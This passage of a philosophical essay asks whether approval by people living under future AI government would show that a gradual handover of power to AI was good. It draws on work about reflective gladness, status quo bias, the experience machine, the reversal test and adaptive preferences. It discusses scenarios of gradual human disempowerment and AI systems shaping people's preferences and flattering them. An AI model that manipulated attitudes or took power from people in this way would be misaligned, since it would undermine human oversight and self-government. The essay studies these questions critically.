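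People may also never decide for or against the extreme step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that each transfer of power could be reasonable while the transfers together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise goals. Once the treasury has lost its human economists, handing tax policy to an AI system may be the sensible choice. The people who make that choice can be right about it without showing that the whole series of transfers was a good idea. They chose from a position that earlier transfers had put them in, and they might have preferred never to be there.

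Experience of the modest step is also a limited guide to the extreme one. Someone who has employed an honest accountant for ten years knows how he behaves when she can inspect the books and fire him. She knows much less about how he would behave if she gave him control of her money that she could never take back. Similarly, people who have lived only under AI systems they could overrule have no experience of living under systems they can't.

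Douglas considers an objection that becomes stronger here. If we do not take the modest step (Mild), we will have different descendants, and they may reject the extreme one (Extreme). Their refusal might seem to cancel out the approval of the descendants we would have had after Mild. He answers that they might be as likely to choose Extreme as not, and that in any case, without experience of Mild, they would be no better informed than we are.

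That answer works well for gene therapy, because people who never tried it would have learned little about it. But people who kept control over AI would have two more centuries of experience governing themselves, perhaps with the help of very capable AI advisers. Each group of descendants would know more than we do about its own way of life, but less than the other group about the alternative. Douglas's reason for trusting later people therefore applies to both groups.

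### Why people can be glad of a bad decision

Most people in the contented society never chose the handover, but they approve of it in retrospect. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines when someone can use that kind of approval to make a decision. She was once choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should work. By being glad, she means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, whatever one's mood.

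Harman suggests that a principle she calls Reflection for Desires may seem to justify this reasoning. According to the principle, a person should prefer something to be true now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she will not then be in a worse position to know the facts or judge values. Some philosophers accept a similar principle about belief, on which people should treat their future selves as experts if those selves will be at least as well informed as they are now.

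The principle does not apply when a person's later gladness would be unreasonable. Harman imagines a drug that would warp her perceptions, so that she made choices that seriously harmed her and was happy with them. She would be glad she took the drug, but unreasonably. This is much like Douglas's worry about corruption. If it were the only problem, we could trust later people's approval whenever their judgement was sound.

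Harman thinks the principle can fail even then. She imagines a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. The girl knows that motherhood would disrupt her education and that she would be a better parent later. She also knows that once she had the child, she would love him and not wish she had waited. That later preference would be reasonable, but it would be a bad reason to conceive now.

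In another case, the parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, can give him a cochlear implant, which would let him understand speech and function among hearing people. Without it, he would probably grow up to be a happy deaf man whose friends, interests and strengths owed a good deal to his deafness. His parents would love him as he was and would not wish he had become someone quite different. Harman thinks they should still choose the implant because, in her view, deafness closes off more than it offers.

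Her explanation is that what we can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom we love. The young mother has a reason to be glad because she loves her child. She did not have that reason before she conceived. She need not have learned anything new or become a better judge of what matters. She can reasonably say both that she should have waited and that she is glad she did not.

One could reply that preferences aim at what is good, so a mother who prefers a worse outcome must be making a mistake, even if an understandable one. *Rationality and Reflective Endorsement* (2008), an early reply to Harman on a philosophy blog, leans toward accepting this conclusion. The disagreement matters little for the handover, because if love leads people to prefer worse outcomes, their preference is weak evidence that the outcome was better, whether or not the preference is reasonable.

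People in the contented society have this kind of attachment. A woman there may know that neither she nor her daughter would have been born if humans had kept control. She can be glad of the handover for her daughter's sake even if it destroyed most of the future's value. Very few people born in Europe since 1945 would exist if the Second World War had not happened, but their attachment to their families is not evidence that the war was good.

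The philosopher Jay Wallace goes further, and *Can We Intend the Past* describes his argument that loving something involves being willing, in a sense, to bring about whatever it needed in order to exist, including past wrongs. A review of his book *The View from Here* describes a political version, the "bourgeois predicament", in which people in rich societies want to affirm their lives and projects without reservation, but those projects depend on an unjust world. If attachment works this way, people in almost any tolerable society will be disposed to affirm its history, so their approval is weak evidence that the history went well.

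Harman still thinks that expecting to be glad of a choice is usually a reason to believe one should make it. The reasoning about her paper was good because finishing it mattered more than seeing the film, and this was also why she would be glad. But several things can defeat such a reason, including misleading evidence, attachment to a particular person, and an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

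We can ask people for their reasons to tell whether attachment is influencing their approval. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, discusses a woman who cannot imagine being a parent and asks her friends about it. If a friend says only that she could not bear to be without her son, her answer is little evidence of whether parenthood improved her life. A friend gives much better evidence if she weighs the benefits of parenthood against its burdens and against the life she might otherwise have led.

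One could question people in the contented society the same way. If a man is glad of the handover because he would not otherwise have met his husband, that gives nobody in 2026 a reason to want it. But if he says the courts are fair and there has been no war for two hundred years, those reasons would have counted before the handover too, and other people may be able to check them.

Harman's prospective mother has a further advantage because she can talk to people who had children and people who did not, whereas humanity as a whole will take only one path. If some countries handed government to AI and others did not, people could compare the results, but only while some countries still had human governments.

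### What the people who kept control would say

Present people would be deciding for others, so a parent's decision for a child is a closer comparison than a woman's decision about her own evening. *Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) takes an example from the journalist A. J. Liebling. An old clown from the Fratellini family said that his father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it, though he acknowledged that some people would disapprove.

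The father could have correctly predicted that his son would be glad. He might even have had good evidence, if his own father had broken his legs and he was glad of it. Howard still thinks the prediction obviously didn't justify what he did.

Howard disagrees with Harman about deafness, however. She does not accept that a deaf life is worse than a hearing one, and thinks that parents who decline the implant may be making the right decision for a bad reason. The fact that the child will be glad of the implant would be an equally bad reason to choose it. In both cases, the parents have considered how he will feel in only one of the possible futures. This criticism does not require ranking deaf and hearing lives, which is an advantage when people disagree about the ranking, as they do about life under AI.

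Howard finds the same fault in decisions that involve no deep attachment. Someone who spends the evening working on a paper may be glad she made progress, but she would have been just as glad if she had caught up with an old friend instead. To learn anything from her later attitudes, she has to consider how she would feel after each evening.

A stricter view would ignore later approval altogether if the decision caused it. Howard discusses John Rawls's case of a psychiatrist whose treatment, such as shock therapy, makes a patient abandon one philosophical belief for another. The patient may later endorse both the new belief and the treatment, but Rawls thinks this is irrelevant to whether the psychiatrist was justified. Howard thinks Rawls dismisses the approval too quickly, since education also gives children some of the values by which they later approve of it. Later approval counts only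 if people have independent reasons for it, rather than approving merely because the treatment implanted the attitude.

Her own rule is to compare the attitudes a person would have in all the relevant futures. Predicted gladness can justify a decision made for someone if that person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. The clown's father fails this test because his son would also reasonably have been glad if his legs had not been broken. With broken legs, the son's gladness might only be a way of coping with having few other options. Comparing the two futures therefore favours leaving his legs alone.

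Howard thinks that Stevie could reasonably be glad whichever choice his parents made, so his later attitudes cannot settle which one they should make. One may still be better than the other, so the parents have to go on deliberating on other grounds. They also should not decide by asking in which future he would be more glad. Harman gives an example of why this would fail. Mary has four children and is barely coping, and a fifth would make all of them considerably worse off. She would love the fifth child passionately but feel only mild satisfaction if she sensibly stopped at four, so the worse decision would leave her more strongly glad.

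To apply Howard's rule to the handover, we have to imagine people living two centuries from now in a world where humans kept control. They would probably love their own children, take pride in the elections they grew up with, and feel uneasy about a world run by machines. Perhaps 95% of them would also be content. If so, neither supporters nor opponents of the handover can justify their position by citing the approval of the people who would live with the result.

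To use Howard's rule in favour of the handover, critics would have to show that people who kept control would reasonably regret doing so. They might, if they had suffered wars and epidemics that AI government would have prevented. Their regret would be stronger evidence than the contentment of people on either path, because attachment to their own lives would incline them to approve of their history. Even so, it would not be conclusive, because Harman leaves open whether an aversion could make it reasonable to regret the right choice.

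The rule also fits a child better than it fits a whole population. Stevie exists whether or not he has the implant, but a handover would change which people exist. Howard also asks whether a decision is a permissible way to treat someone, and a permissible decision need not be the best one. Parents may reasonably choose something less than the best for a child because they have other things to care for. A handover might therefore satisfy the rule and leave the people living after it with no complaint, yet still lose most of the future's value.

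Work on AI alignment has begun to use later approval as a standard. One of the criteria *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes is "reflective endorsement", which measures how far a person, judging by their final preferences, supports what happened. It can detect harm that an immediate rating would miss, because people sometimes regret what pleased them at the time. But by this criterion alone, the clown's father did well. A designer who followed Howard would also ask what the person would have thought in the end if the AI system had taken any of the other courses available to it.

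### How much approval should change one's mind

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what the strength of approval depends on. Suppose that someone considers it equally likely that the handover was good or bad. She thinks that later people would approve with a probability of 90% if it was good and 30% if it was bad. If they approve, the probability that it was good becomes

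(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 75%.

Now suppose that AI systems shape people's attitudes so effectively that approval is 95% likely whether or not the change was good. The calculation becomes 0.475 ÷ 0.95, which is 50%, so she has learned nothing from their approval. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) explains how this might happen through AI systems that learn what engages people, personalise persuasion and so can help create the preferences they then satisfy.

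She will probably not know whether such shaping has taken place. The table shows some other possibilities, each starting from even odds.

| Assumption | Approval if good | Approval if bad | Probability of good, given approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge for themselves | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Shaping makes approval likely either way | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Shaping has an even chance of occurring, whether the change is good or bad | 92.5% | 62.5% | 60% |
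| Shaping follows 20% of good changes and 80% of bad ones | 91% | 82% | 53% |
| Bad AI rule is better at pleasing people | 80% | 90% | 47% |

In the last row, approval counts slightly against the change. This can happen if what pleases people also harms them, and flattery by current AI systems is a small example. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments in which participants rated flattering responses about 9% higher in quality than non-flattering ones. They also considered the flattering system more capable and more moral, although flattery made their own judgement worse.

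People sometimes withdraw their approval. Sharma and colleagues looked at ratings of conversations with Claude and found that approval was well below average where users had shown signs of acting against their own values, but above average where users had adopted false beliefs. Part of the difference arises because the researchers counted expressions of regret among the signs that someone had acted against their values. The difference still suggests that approval is more informative about harms that people can notice. They would notice if AI government made them ill or poor, but they could easily miss that it had wasted most of what the future could have held.

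Disapproval could be informative even if approval is not. Suppose good and bad AI government are equally likely, and people would approve with a probability of 99% under good government and 95% under bad. Their approval would raise the probability that the government was good only from 50% to 51%. Their disapproval would lower it to 17%, because disapproval is five times as likely under bad government. Anyone studying the contented society should therefore pay particular attention to what the discontented 5% say and whether their number is growing.

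The example leaves out a lot. It starts from even odds, but someone who began with a 10% probability that the handover was good would reach only 25% on the most favourable figures. It also treats the change as either good or bad, whereas calling it a catastrophe is a claim about how much value the future has lost. Finally, it treats people's approval only as evidence, but if desire theorists are right about well-being, approval may also be part of what makes the change good for them.

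The calculation also counts the whole population's approval as a single piece of evidence. If three people approved independently, each with the 90% and 30% probabilities, their approval would raise the probability that the change was good from 50% to 96%. But the judgments of eight billion people who learned from the same AI tutors would be far from independent, so their agreement may be little more evidence than one person's approval.

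People today can also only predict whether later people will approve. On the first set of figures, someone starting from even odds already expects approval with a probability of 60%. She should change her mind only if she learns something that makes approval more likely, and what she learns also matters. Learning that AI systems govern fairly would give her a reason to expect approval and a direct reason to favour the handover, whereas learning that entertainment companies can make almost anyone content would only give her a reason to expect approval. Douglas similarly advises asking why one step would lead to the next.

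Later approval alone should usually make an undecided person only slightly more confident that the change was good. It deserves more weight if people can explain their approval with reasons others can check, know a good deal about the alternative, and were free to say they disapproved. It deserves very little weight if they would have approved of almost anything.

The same standards apply to people today who disapprove of the handover. They grew up with elections, learned at school to value them, and are attached to their lives. If they would be 90% likely to disapprove whether AI government was good or bad, their disapproval would also leave a 50% probability that the handover was bad unchanged. If they would be 80% likely to disapprove of bad AI government and 50% likely to disapprove of good AI government, their disapproval would raise that probability from 50% to 62%.

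Present disapproval has one advantage over later approval, since the handover did not produce it. But people who disapprove now have lived under human government, which helped to produce their preference for it. Anyone who discounts later approval because of how people grew up must discount present disapproval too, and needs some other argument about which society is better. A critic of AI rule starts to give one when she explains how the machines might misuse the resources of the solar system. If she says only that the idea appals her, that is about as much evidence as a contented citizen's statement that she is glad.

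## Is the worry only a bias towards the way things are?

People alive today may object to government by AI mainly because humans govern now. Critics who call this status quo bias can cite several decades of experiments.

### Evidence that people favour what they already have

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students, mostly first-year business students, questionnaires about imaginary decisions. In one, the student inherits money from a great-uncle and can invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. In the neutral version, the inheritance is a sum of money. In the others, the great-uncle had already put much of it into one of the four investments, and changing it would cost almost nothing. In the neutral version, 32% of students chose municipal bonds, compared with 47% when the great-uncle already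 held them and 21% when he held one of the other investments.

Only 19 students read the version in which he held the bonds, and nobody earned anything by choosing well. But the same pattern appeared in most of the other decisions. Samuelson and Zeckhauser illustrate the average size of the effect with an election. Two candidates who would otherwise tie would finish 59% to 41% if one of them already held the office. With four equally popular candidates, the incumbent would get 38.5% and each challenger 20.5%.

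Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, thought the original samples were too small to measure the effect precisely, so they repeated the experiment with two groups of just over 300 Americans, using four of the decisions. They found the bias in three of them, including the investments, but little sign of it when people chose the colour of a new car. One explanation they offer is that buyers who change the colour pay nothing and know exactly what they will get, whereas in the other decisions people could imagine costs and uncertainties that the story did not mention. Some of what looks like bias may therefore be ordinary caution, and people would have much more reason to be cautious about transferring government to AI.

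Another of the 1988 experiments shows that the bias can affect a judgement without determining it. Students playing a water commissioner divided scarce water between a town and its farmers, after reading how much the previous commissioner had given the town. On average, they gave the town 153,000 acre-feet when the previous allocation was 100,000, and 200,000 when it was 300,000. Tripling the previous allocation raised the students' average by less than a third, because they also considered what the town and the farmers needed.

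Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found that the bias was weaker when people strongly preferred one option, so it might have little influence on people who feel strongly about self-government. But they expected larger effects outside the classroom, where people have lived with an arrangement and feel committed to it, and everyone alive today has lived under human government.

### The experience machine

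The closest experimental parallel to the contented society is Nozick's experience machine, whose users would not know that their experiences were simulated. Many philosophers took people's refusal to enter it as proof that they value contact with reality as well as pleasure. In both the machine and the contented society, life is pleasant but lacks something that people today value, and most of those inside do not mind.

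Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse the experience machine because they believe they are already living in reality. To test this, he reversed the story in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010). In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door and explains that, because of a mix-up, your brain has been connected to an experience machine all your life. He apologises and asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

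De Brigard put the question to 72 American undergraduates, with about 24 reading each version. In the neutral version, which did not describe their real life, 54% chose to leave the machine. Only 13% chose to leave when told they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The Monaco result is the most surprising, because leaving would have given those students both reality and great wealth. When De Brigard added to the neutral version that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew, 59% chose to stay. He concluded that people's reaction to Nozick's story is not evidence that they value being in touch with reality.

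The groups were small, and De Brigard did not give any of them Nozick's original story for comparison. The 13% figure applies only to the prison version, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports it as the result of the whole experiment. The reversed story also has the opposite fault to Nozick's. It makes the machine the status quo, so if people favour whatever they have, their answers will exaggerate how much they like the machine.

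In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Dan Weijers (2014) tried to remove the bias towards the status quo, whether that was reality or the machine. He first gave Nozick's story to 79 students in New Zealand, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. Other students read about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and he must now choose one of the two for good. Of these 77 students, 55% said that he should choose the machine.

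The share favouring reality therefore fell from 84% to 45%, but status quo bias may explain only part of this. In his conference slides *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), Weijers attributes 16 points of a 40-percentage-point difference to removing distractions, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to making neither life the status quo. On these figures, the status quo directly accounts for less than a third of the change. It may account for more, since people choosing for a stranger are also not defending a life they are used to.

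The philosopher Basil Smith offered another explanation of De Brigard's results, that students who left the machine would have lost their friends and their home, which it is reasonable to want to keep. Some of Weijers's later results fit this. When he asked 140 Americans whether they should enter a machine that simulated improved versions of their favourite people, 42% said yes. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68% said yes. Much of what people wanted to keep was the company of people they loved. A transfer of government to AI need not separate anyone from family or friends, so refusal to enter Nozick's machine may exaggerate how much people would mind losing self-government.

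Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story of Boris so that he would be equally happy in either life, and 73 of 81 people (90%) said he should choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because it didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference. A more serious limitation is that someone who cares about reality only slightly will still choose it when the two lives are equally happy. Rowland thinks many people value both pleasure and reality but give more weight to pleasure.

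If people value self-government in a similar way, most would choose it over an equally happy life under AI, but many would give it up for enough peace and health. Losing it would then be a real loss but not a catastrophe. But the experiments concern how well one person's life goes, and someone may accept the machine for Boris while thinking that humanity as a whole should not enter one.

A similar experiment could test attitudes to AI government. Researchers could ask some people whether humans should hand over power to AI, and ask others to imagine that AI systems have governed well for centuries and that humans could now take over. Suppose 85% choose human government when it already exists and 40% choose it when AI already governs. Without status quo bias, the two figures should be about the same, so the 45-point gap would measure the effect of the starting point. But 40% would want human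 government even when it required a change.

### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to look for status quo bias in a moral argument without running an experiment. Their main example is a safe and affordable treatment that would make everyone more intelligent. Some people expect its overall consequences to be bad. Bostrom and Ord ask them to consider a treatment that would safely make everyone less intelligent. If they think that would be bad too, they are committed to saying that human intelligence is now at a local optimum, a level from which a small change either way makes things worse. Few possible levels of intelligence are likely to be local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were. People who believe it is should explain why, and if they cannot, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

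Bostrom and Ord consider several possible explanations:

- Adaptation: evolution may already have found the best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. This explanation fails if conditions have changed, or if what helped our ancestors reproduce is different from what makes life go well.
- Transition costs: a better arrangement may not be worth the cost of switching, which may be why the United States has not gone metric. But people pay these costs once, while the benefits can last indefinitely.
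- Risk: a change could do more harm than anyone expects. It could also do more good, so uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. A group of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans could not have foreseen literature or music.

Bostrom and Ord also consider the view that only benefits to people who will exist anyway matter morally. They do not think any of these explanations justifies opposing the treatment, but they accept that intuitions about costs and risks may be biased. They therefore add a double reversal test. Suppose a poison in the water supply will cause everyone mild brain damage, and people take a permanent treatment that raises their intelligence just enough to cancel the damage. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before. Hardly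 anyone would add new poison to the water to prevent this. If so, they argue, it is hard to see why people should refuse the same treatment when there was never any poison.

To apply the reversal test to a handover, we can treat the amount of influence people have over their collective future as the quantity that changes. Someone who fears disempowerment thinks that less influence would be worse, so we ask whether they think more would be worse too. Many would say no. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, call for faster, more representative and more robust democratic processes. People who want this do not think that the present amount of human influence is ideal, so they pass the test. Bostrom and Ord similarly accept that the philosopher Michael Sandel's opposition to genetic enhancement may pass, because he seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children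 are like.

Other opponents of AI government reject every proposal to give more say to either machines or citizens. They have to show why the present amount of human influence is right. One possible answer is that there is more than one kind of human influence. A world government might make humanity much better at steering its future while leaving most people with less power than they have now. Someone can oppose both that government and rule by AI because each would take power from ordinary people.

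Bostrom and Ord also say that their test gives a less definite result for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. Suppose human influence is now at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone might think that 30 would be better, because voters should not set interest rates, and still think that 2 would be terrible. She can oppose the contented society without claiming that 40 is ideal.

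The double reversal test also does little to support the critics if only human influence changes. To use it in favour of a handover, they need a case in which people would give decisions to machines just to stop human influence from rising. Suppose a harmless infection made everyone more patient and better at compromise, so that elections and treaties worked far better. People who value self-government would welcome this, and they would not hand the courts to AI systems just to bring human influence back to its old level.

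Critics can make the reversal test harder to pass by including what people would get in return for their influence. Voters could gain influence by abolishing independent central banks and deciding criminal cases by referendum, but many would refuse because the decisions would be worse. If they also refuse to give up influence for better decisions, they seem to believe that today's balance between the two is right.

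They could answer that countries have spent two centuries finding out what to leave to experts, which is a version of the argument from adaptation. But those countries were choosing between voters and human experts. If AI systems make much better decisions than any human expert, the old balance is probably out of date, and it may be sensible to delegate more. That supports letting machines make some important decisions, such as setting hospital budgets, but it does not show that people should give them all up. Transition costs are a weak reason to oppose even giving them all up, since a prosperous society would recover. Risk is a better reason, particularly if people could later give up extra influence but could never regain influence they had lost.

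Clarke (2016) thinks the reversal test applies to fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord believe, and that they overlook one way of meeting the burden of proof. Even in its original form, the test identifies people who need to give a reason but does not show that they have none.

### Do people control their future now?

Another objection is that humanity does not control its future now, so people who fear disempowerment cannot say what they are defending. Even if most citizens of a democracy wanted a company to switch off a data centre, they might not get their way, and it certainly would not happen quickly. Wealthy people and large firms already have far more influence than others. Nobody decided that the climate should warm, and governments keep arming against one another even though they would all prefer to spend less on their militaries.

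Part of this complaint is about how people share power among themselves. The data centre's owners, judges or a constitution may stop a majority from closing it, and these are all either people or made by people. A large enough majority that cared enough could elect different legislators and change the law. In the contented society, no majority could do this, however large, and neither could any other group of humans.

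Humanity has also sometimes acted together on purpose. A worldwide vaccination campaign eradicated smallpox by 1980, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. These examples show that people have some control, but there are too few of them to show that people have much.

If people have little control, a handover takes less from them. Greaves's formula allows for this, because the future that people could otherwise expect includes all their failures to cooperate. On the earlier figures, a contented future worth 15 is a catastrophe if humans would otherwise have achieved 100, since the limit is then 20. If wars and bad government mean they could expect only 50, the limit falls to 10, and the same contented future is no longer a catastrophe. Anyone who calls such a future a catastrophe therefore needs a fairly optimistic view of what humans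 would do with their control.

One reply is that people would lose the chance to gain control they don't yet have. A twelve-year-old boy does not manage his own money, but a court that put him under guardianship for life would take a great deal from him. Someone who argues this way is not defending the status quo, because she hopes that humanity will govern itself better than it ever has. But she has to show that this is likely, since the boy will almost certainly grow up, while nobody has seen a species learn to manage its affairs.

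It is also unclear which course counts as keeping things as they are. Bostrom and Ord point out that people can think of the status quo as the present state of affairs or as what will happen if nobody intervenes. In most discussions of new technology the two coincide, because nothing changes unless someone introduces the technology. They differ in a gradual loss of control, because people have influence now but will lose it if firms and governments carry on delegating to AI, and those who want to keep that influence are the ones asking for new laws.

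Psychologists have also found an omission bias, a tendency to prefer a harm that results from doing nothing over a smaller harm that results from acting. That bias would make people too willing to let the handover happen. Someone who is used to human government may therefore be biased both against losing it and against acting to keep it.

### Keeping valuable things because they exist

Some philosophers defend a preference for what already exists. The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Rescuing Conservatism* that people who value something have a reason to keep that particular thing, even if they could replace it with something somewhat better. A museum offered a slightly better painting in exchange for destroying a good one would have a reason to refuse. Someone who accepted every such exchange would care only about how much value the paintings have, not about the paintings themselves.

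Cohen also thought that a thing could matter to someone because of their history with it, as his old pencil eraser did to him. Neither attitude is status quo bias as this debate defines it, because each starts from something worth valuing. Cohen did not think the reason to preserve such things always outweighs other reasons, and he did not extend it to injustice, which has no value to preserve.

Jacob Nebel develops this idea in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), which Xiao and colleagues list among the attempts to explain the preference as rational. Nebel argues that if rationality requires only that a person's preferences fit together, preferring what one has is not irrational. If rational preferences must also respond to good reasons, Cohen may have identified such a reason. So refusing an exchange in both directions does not by itself prove that someone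 has made a mistake.

Bostrom and Ord accept part of this. They describe an experiment in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap. About half should have wanted the other gift, but roughly 90% kept the one they had. Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may have grown fond of their gifts, which would not be irrational. But they say that someone judging whether a change would be good overall must do more than report what she has grown fond of.

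If self-government is valuable, Cohen's argument gives people who already have it a reason beyond fondness to keep it, even if machines would govern somewhat better. The argument also offers an answer to the reversal test, because existing things can be worth keeping whichever way someone proposes to change them. It is less useful to people under dictatorships, who have no self-government to keep, and it gives no reason to preserve the injustices of human government.

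It is hard to see how this reason could make the contented future a catastrophe. Suppose the limit for a catastrophe is again 20, and the future would be worth 90 if we ignored the loss of an existing practice. That loss would then have to take away more than 70 points. Anyone who gave existing things so much extra weight would have to oppose nearly every great improvement in history, since most of them destroyed some valuable way of life. The spread of cities ended many valuable village customs, and people can regret losing them without thinking that the world lost most of its value.

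Cohen's view therefore justifies regret, perhaps deep regret, and some willingness to accept worse government to keep it human. Someone who calls losing control to AI a catastrophe needs to add that self-government is extremely valuable in itself, or that humans would have built something far better than the machines will. Those claims would support the verdict even if humans had never governed themselves.

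Cohen's argument would also give people a reason to refuse a return to human government two centuries after the handover, because the contented society will by then have valuable practices of its own. These might include festivals and forms of friendship that depend on the leisure machines provide.

### The same charge against later people

Critics who attribute present people's fears to status quo bias have to consider whether it also explains later people's contentment. People in the contented society will have known only AI government. Xiao and colleagues describe research on two related biases, in which people assume without much thought that something is good because it exists, or because it has existed for a long time. After two hundred years, both biases would lead people to think well of AI government.

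Bostrom and Ord describe a study of California electricity customers that shows how this can happen in two populations at once. One group had a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price, including each group's current service. Of the customers with the more reliable supply, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and only 5.7% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with the less reliable supply, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and only 5.8% wanted the more reliable service.

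These effects are much larger than those in the classroom. According to the equation Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted to their results, if 95% of people choose an option when it is the status quo, about 94% would still choose it when no option is the status quo. A bias of that size could hardly explain why nearly everyone in the contented society is content. A bias as large as the one in California might explain much of that contentment, though the two groups of customers may also have differed in other ways, such as how much an outage cost them.

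People in 2026 and people in 2226 may therefore disagree in the way the Californians did. The first group prefers human government and the second prefers AI government, but each might have preferred the other kind if it had grown up with it. Someone who knew only that both groups of customers liked what they had could not tell whether a reliable supply was worth its price. They would also need to know how often the power failed and what the failures cost people. Similarly, the preferences of people in 2026 and 2226 do not show which government is better.

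The charge of bias should make both groups less confident, but it does not give either a reason to adopt the other's view. Someone who is 90% sure that the contented society is the result of a catastrophe might drop to 70% when she realises how much her upbringing has influenced her. To drop below 50%, she would need evidence that AI government is good, and learning that she is biased does not provide any. A contented citizen who learned the same about himself would be in a similar position. People can also be right about something they believe because of a bias. Many of the Californians must have been, since some of them were presumably paying a fair price for the service that suited them.

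## When does the way a preference was formed count against it?

People in 2026 and people in 2226 may each prefer the government they grew up with, but a handover to AI would have helped to produce only the later preference. Defenders of human control can therefore argue that later approval of the handover counts for less.

Stated that simply, the reply is too broad. A woman who can walk again after an operation approves of it because of what it did for her, and nobody should discount her approval for that reason. Her approval would deserve less weight if the operation had left her lame and the surgeon had given her a drug that made her cheerful about it, because the drug would have worked however badly the operation went. So the reply should be that approval loses weight to the extent that a change caused it by some means other than letting people see the merits of the change.

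Douglas already allows that the way a preference was formed can count against it when approval serves as evidence, since a first step may corrupt people's judgement of the next. But people also use approval to justify an arrangement to those who live under it, and even a sincere preference may be unable to justify the arrangement if it was formed in the wrong way.

### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster made this problem famous. Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983, opens with La Fontaine's version of the fable. A nearly starving fox sees apparently ripe grapes high on a trellis. He can't reach them, so he declares them too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine asks whether that wasn't better than complaining.

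In the fable, the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he is convinced that he can't have them. A utilitarian who counts satisfied wants would conclude that he loses nothing by being kept from them, but an opinion formed this way can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster asks why satisfying wants should be the test of a just society if the lack of an option can determine what people want before they choose.

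The contented society may follow the same pattern. If someone asks why its people have no say in government, "they don't want one" is a poor answer if they stopped wanting one because they couldn't have it. In that case, their contentment can't be the whole justification for their position, though this doesn't show that they are unhappy or even worse off.

### What is wrong with the fox's preference?

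Elster objects to adaptive preferences because of how they form. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this as an unconscious process that relieves people's discomfort at wanting what they can't have. Elster contrasts it with deliberate character planning, in which people know their limits and train themselves to want things within them. A dancer who injures her knee and sets out to love teaching is planning her character, and Elster thinks this can be good for her autonomy.

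Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, looks for a principle that separates adaptation from deliberate planning, and rejects three from Elster's book. Elster calls adaptation purely causal, but deliberate planning has causes too. He says that adaptation happens behind a person's back, but so does getting hungry, and there is nothing wrong with the resulting desire to eat. He also says that drives shape adaptive preferences, whereas planners follow their preferences about what to want. Colburn answers with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband would rather not wash the dishes, but also wishes she had no such disobedient feelings. If she suppressed her reluctance in order to satisfy that wish, she would seem less autonomous.

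Colburn's own answer is that it counts against a preference when the influence was covert, meaning that the person who has the preference cannot be aware of what explains it. The fox is an example, because he could hardly keep thinking the grapes were sour if he knew he thought so only because they were out of reach. In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (Colburn 2015), Colburn adds that satisfying a preference makes a life go better only if the preference has no covert explanation. If people in the contented society could not stay content once they knew what made them so, their contentment would not show that their lives were going well.

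In *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011), Bruckner denies that covert influence shows anything wrong with a preference. He considers someone who learns what really caused her to like ice cream and still likes it. What started a preference may differ from what sustains it. Bruckner had already argued that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that whether one is good depends on how the person judges it on reflection. He now adds that people should reflect on how a preference arose as well as on what it is for. He admits that the idea of reflection needs work, because people can endorse irrational things after thinking about them, and requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding.

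Other writers look at what people want rather than how they came to want it. *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010) distinguishes Elster's complaint about autonomy from the objections of Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen, who worry that deprived people learn to be satisfied with too little. But a preference can have a troubling history and admirable content. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew imagines that you offer a visitor an ornament because you always want others to have what they want. Your family made you this way by punishing you whenever you wanted something for yourself. Pettigrew thinks the visitor does wrong to accept the gift, though less wrong than taking it without an offer.

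A preference that was formed in a bad way may not be bad for the person who has it. Terlazzo argues that once an experience has changed someone and given her adaptive preferences, satisfying them can be better for her than getting anything she would otherwise have wanted. But before the change, a different experience that would not have led her to adapt might have been better for her. Terlazzo thinks both claims hold on all the most widely defended theories of well-being.

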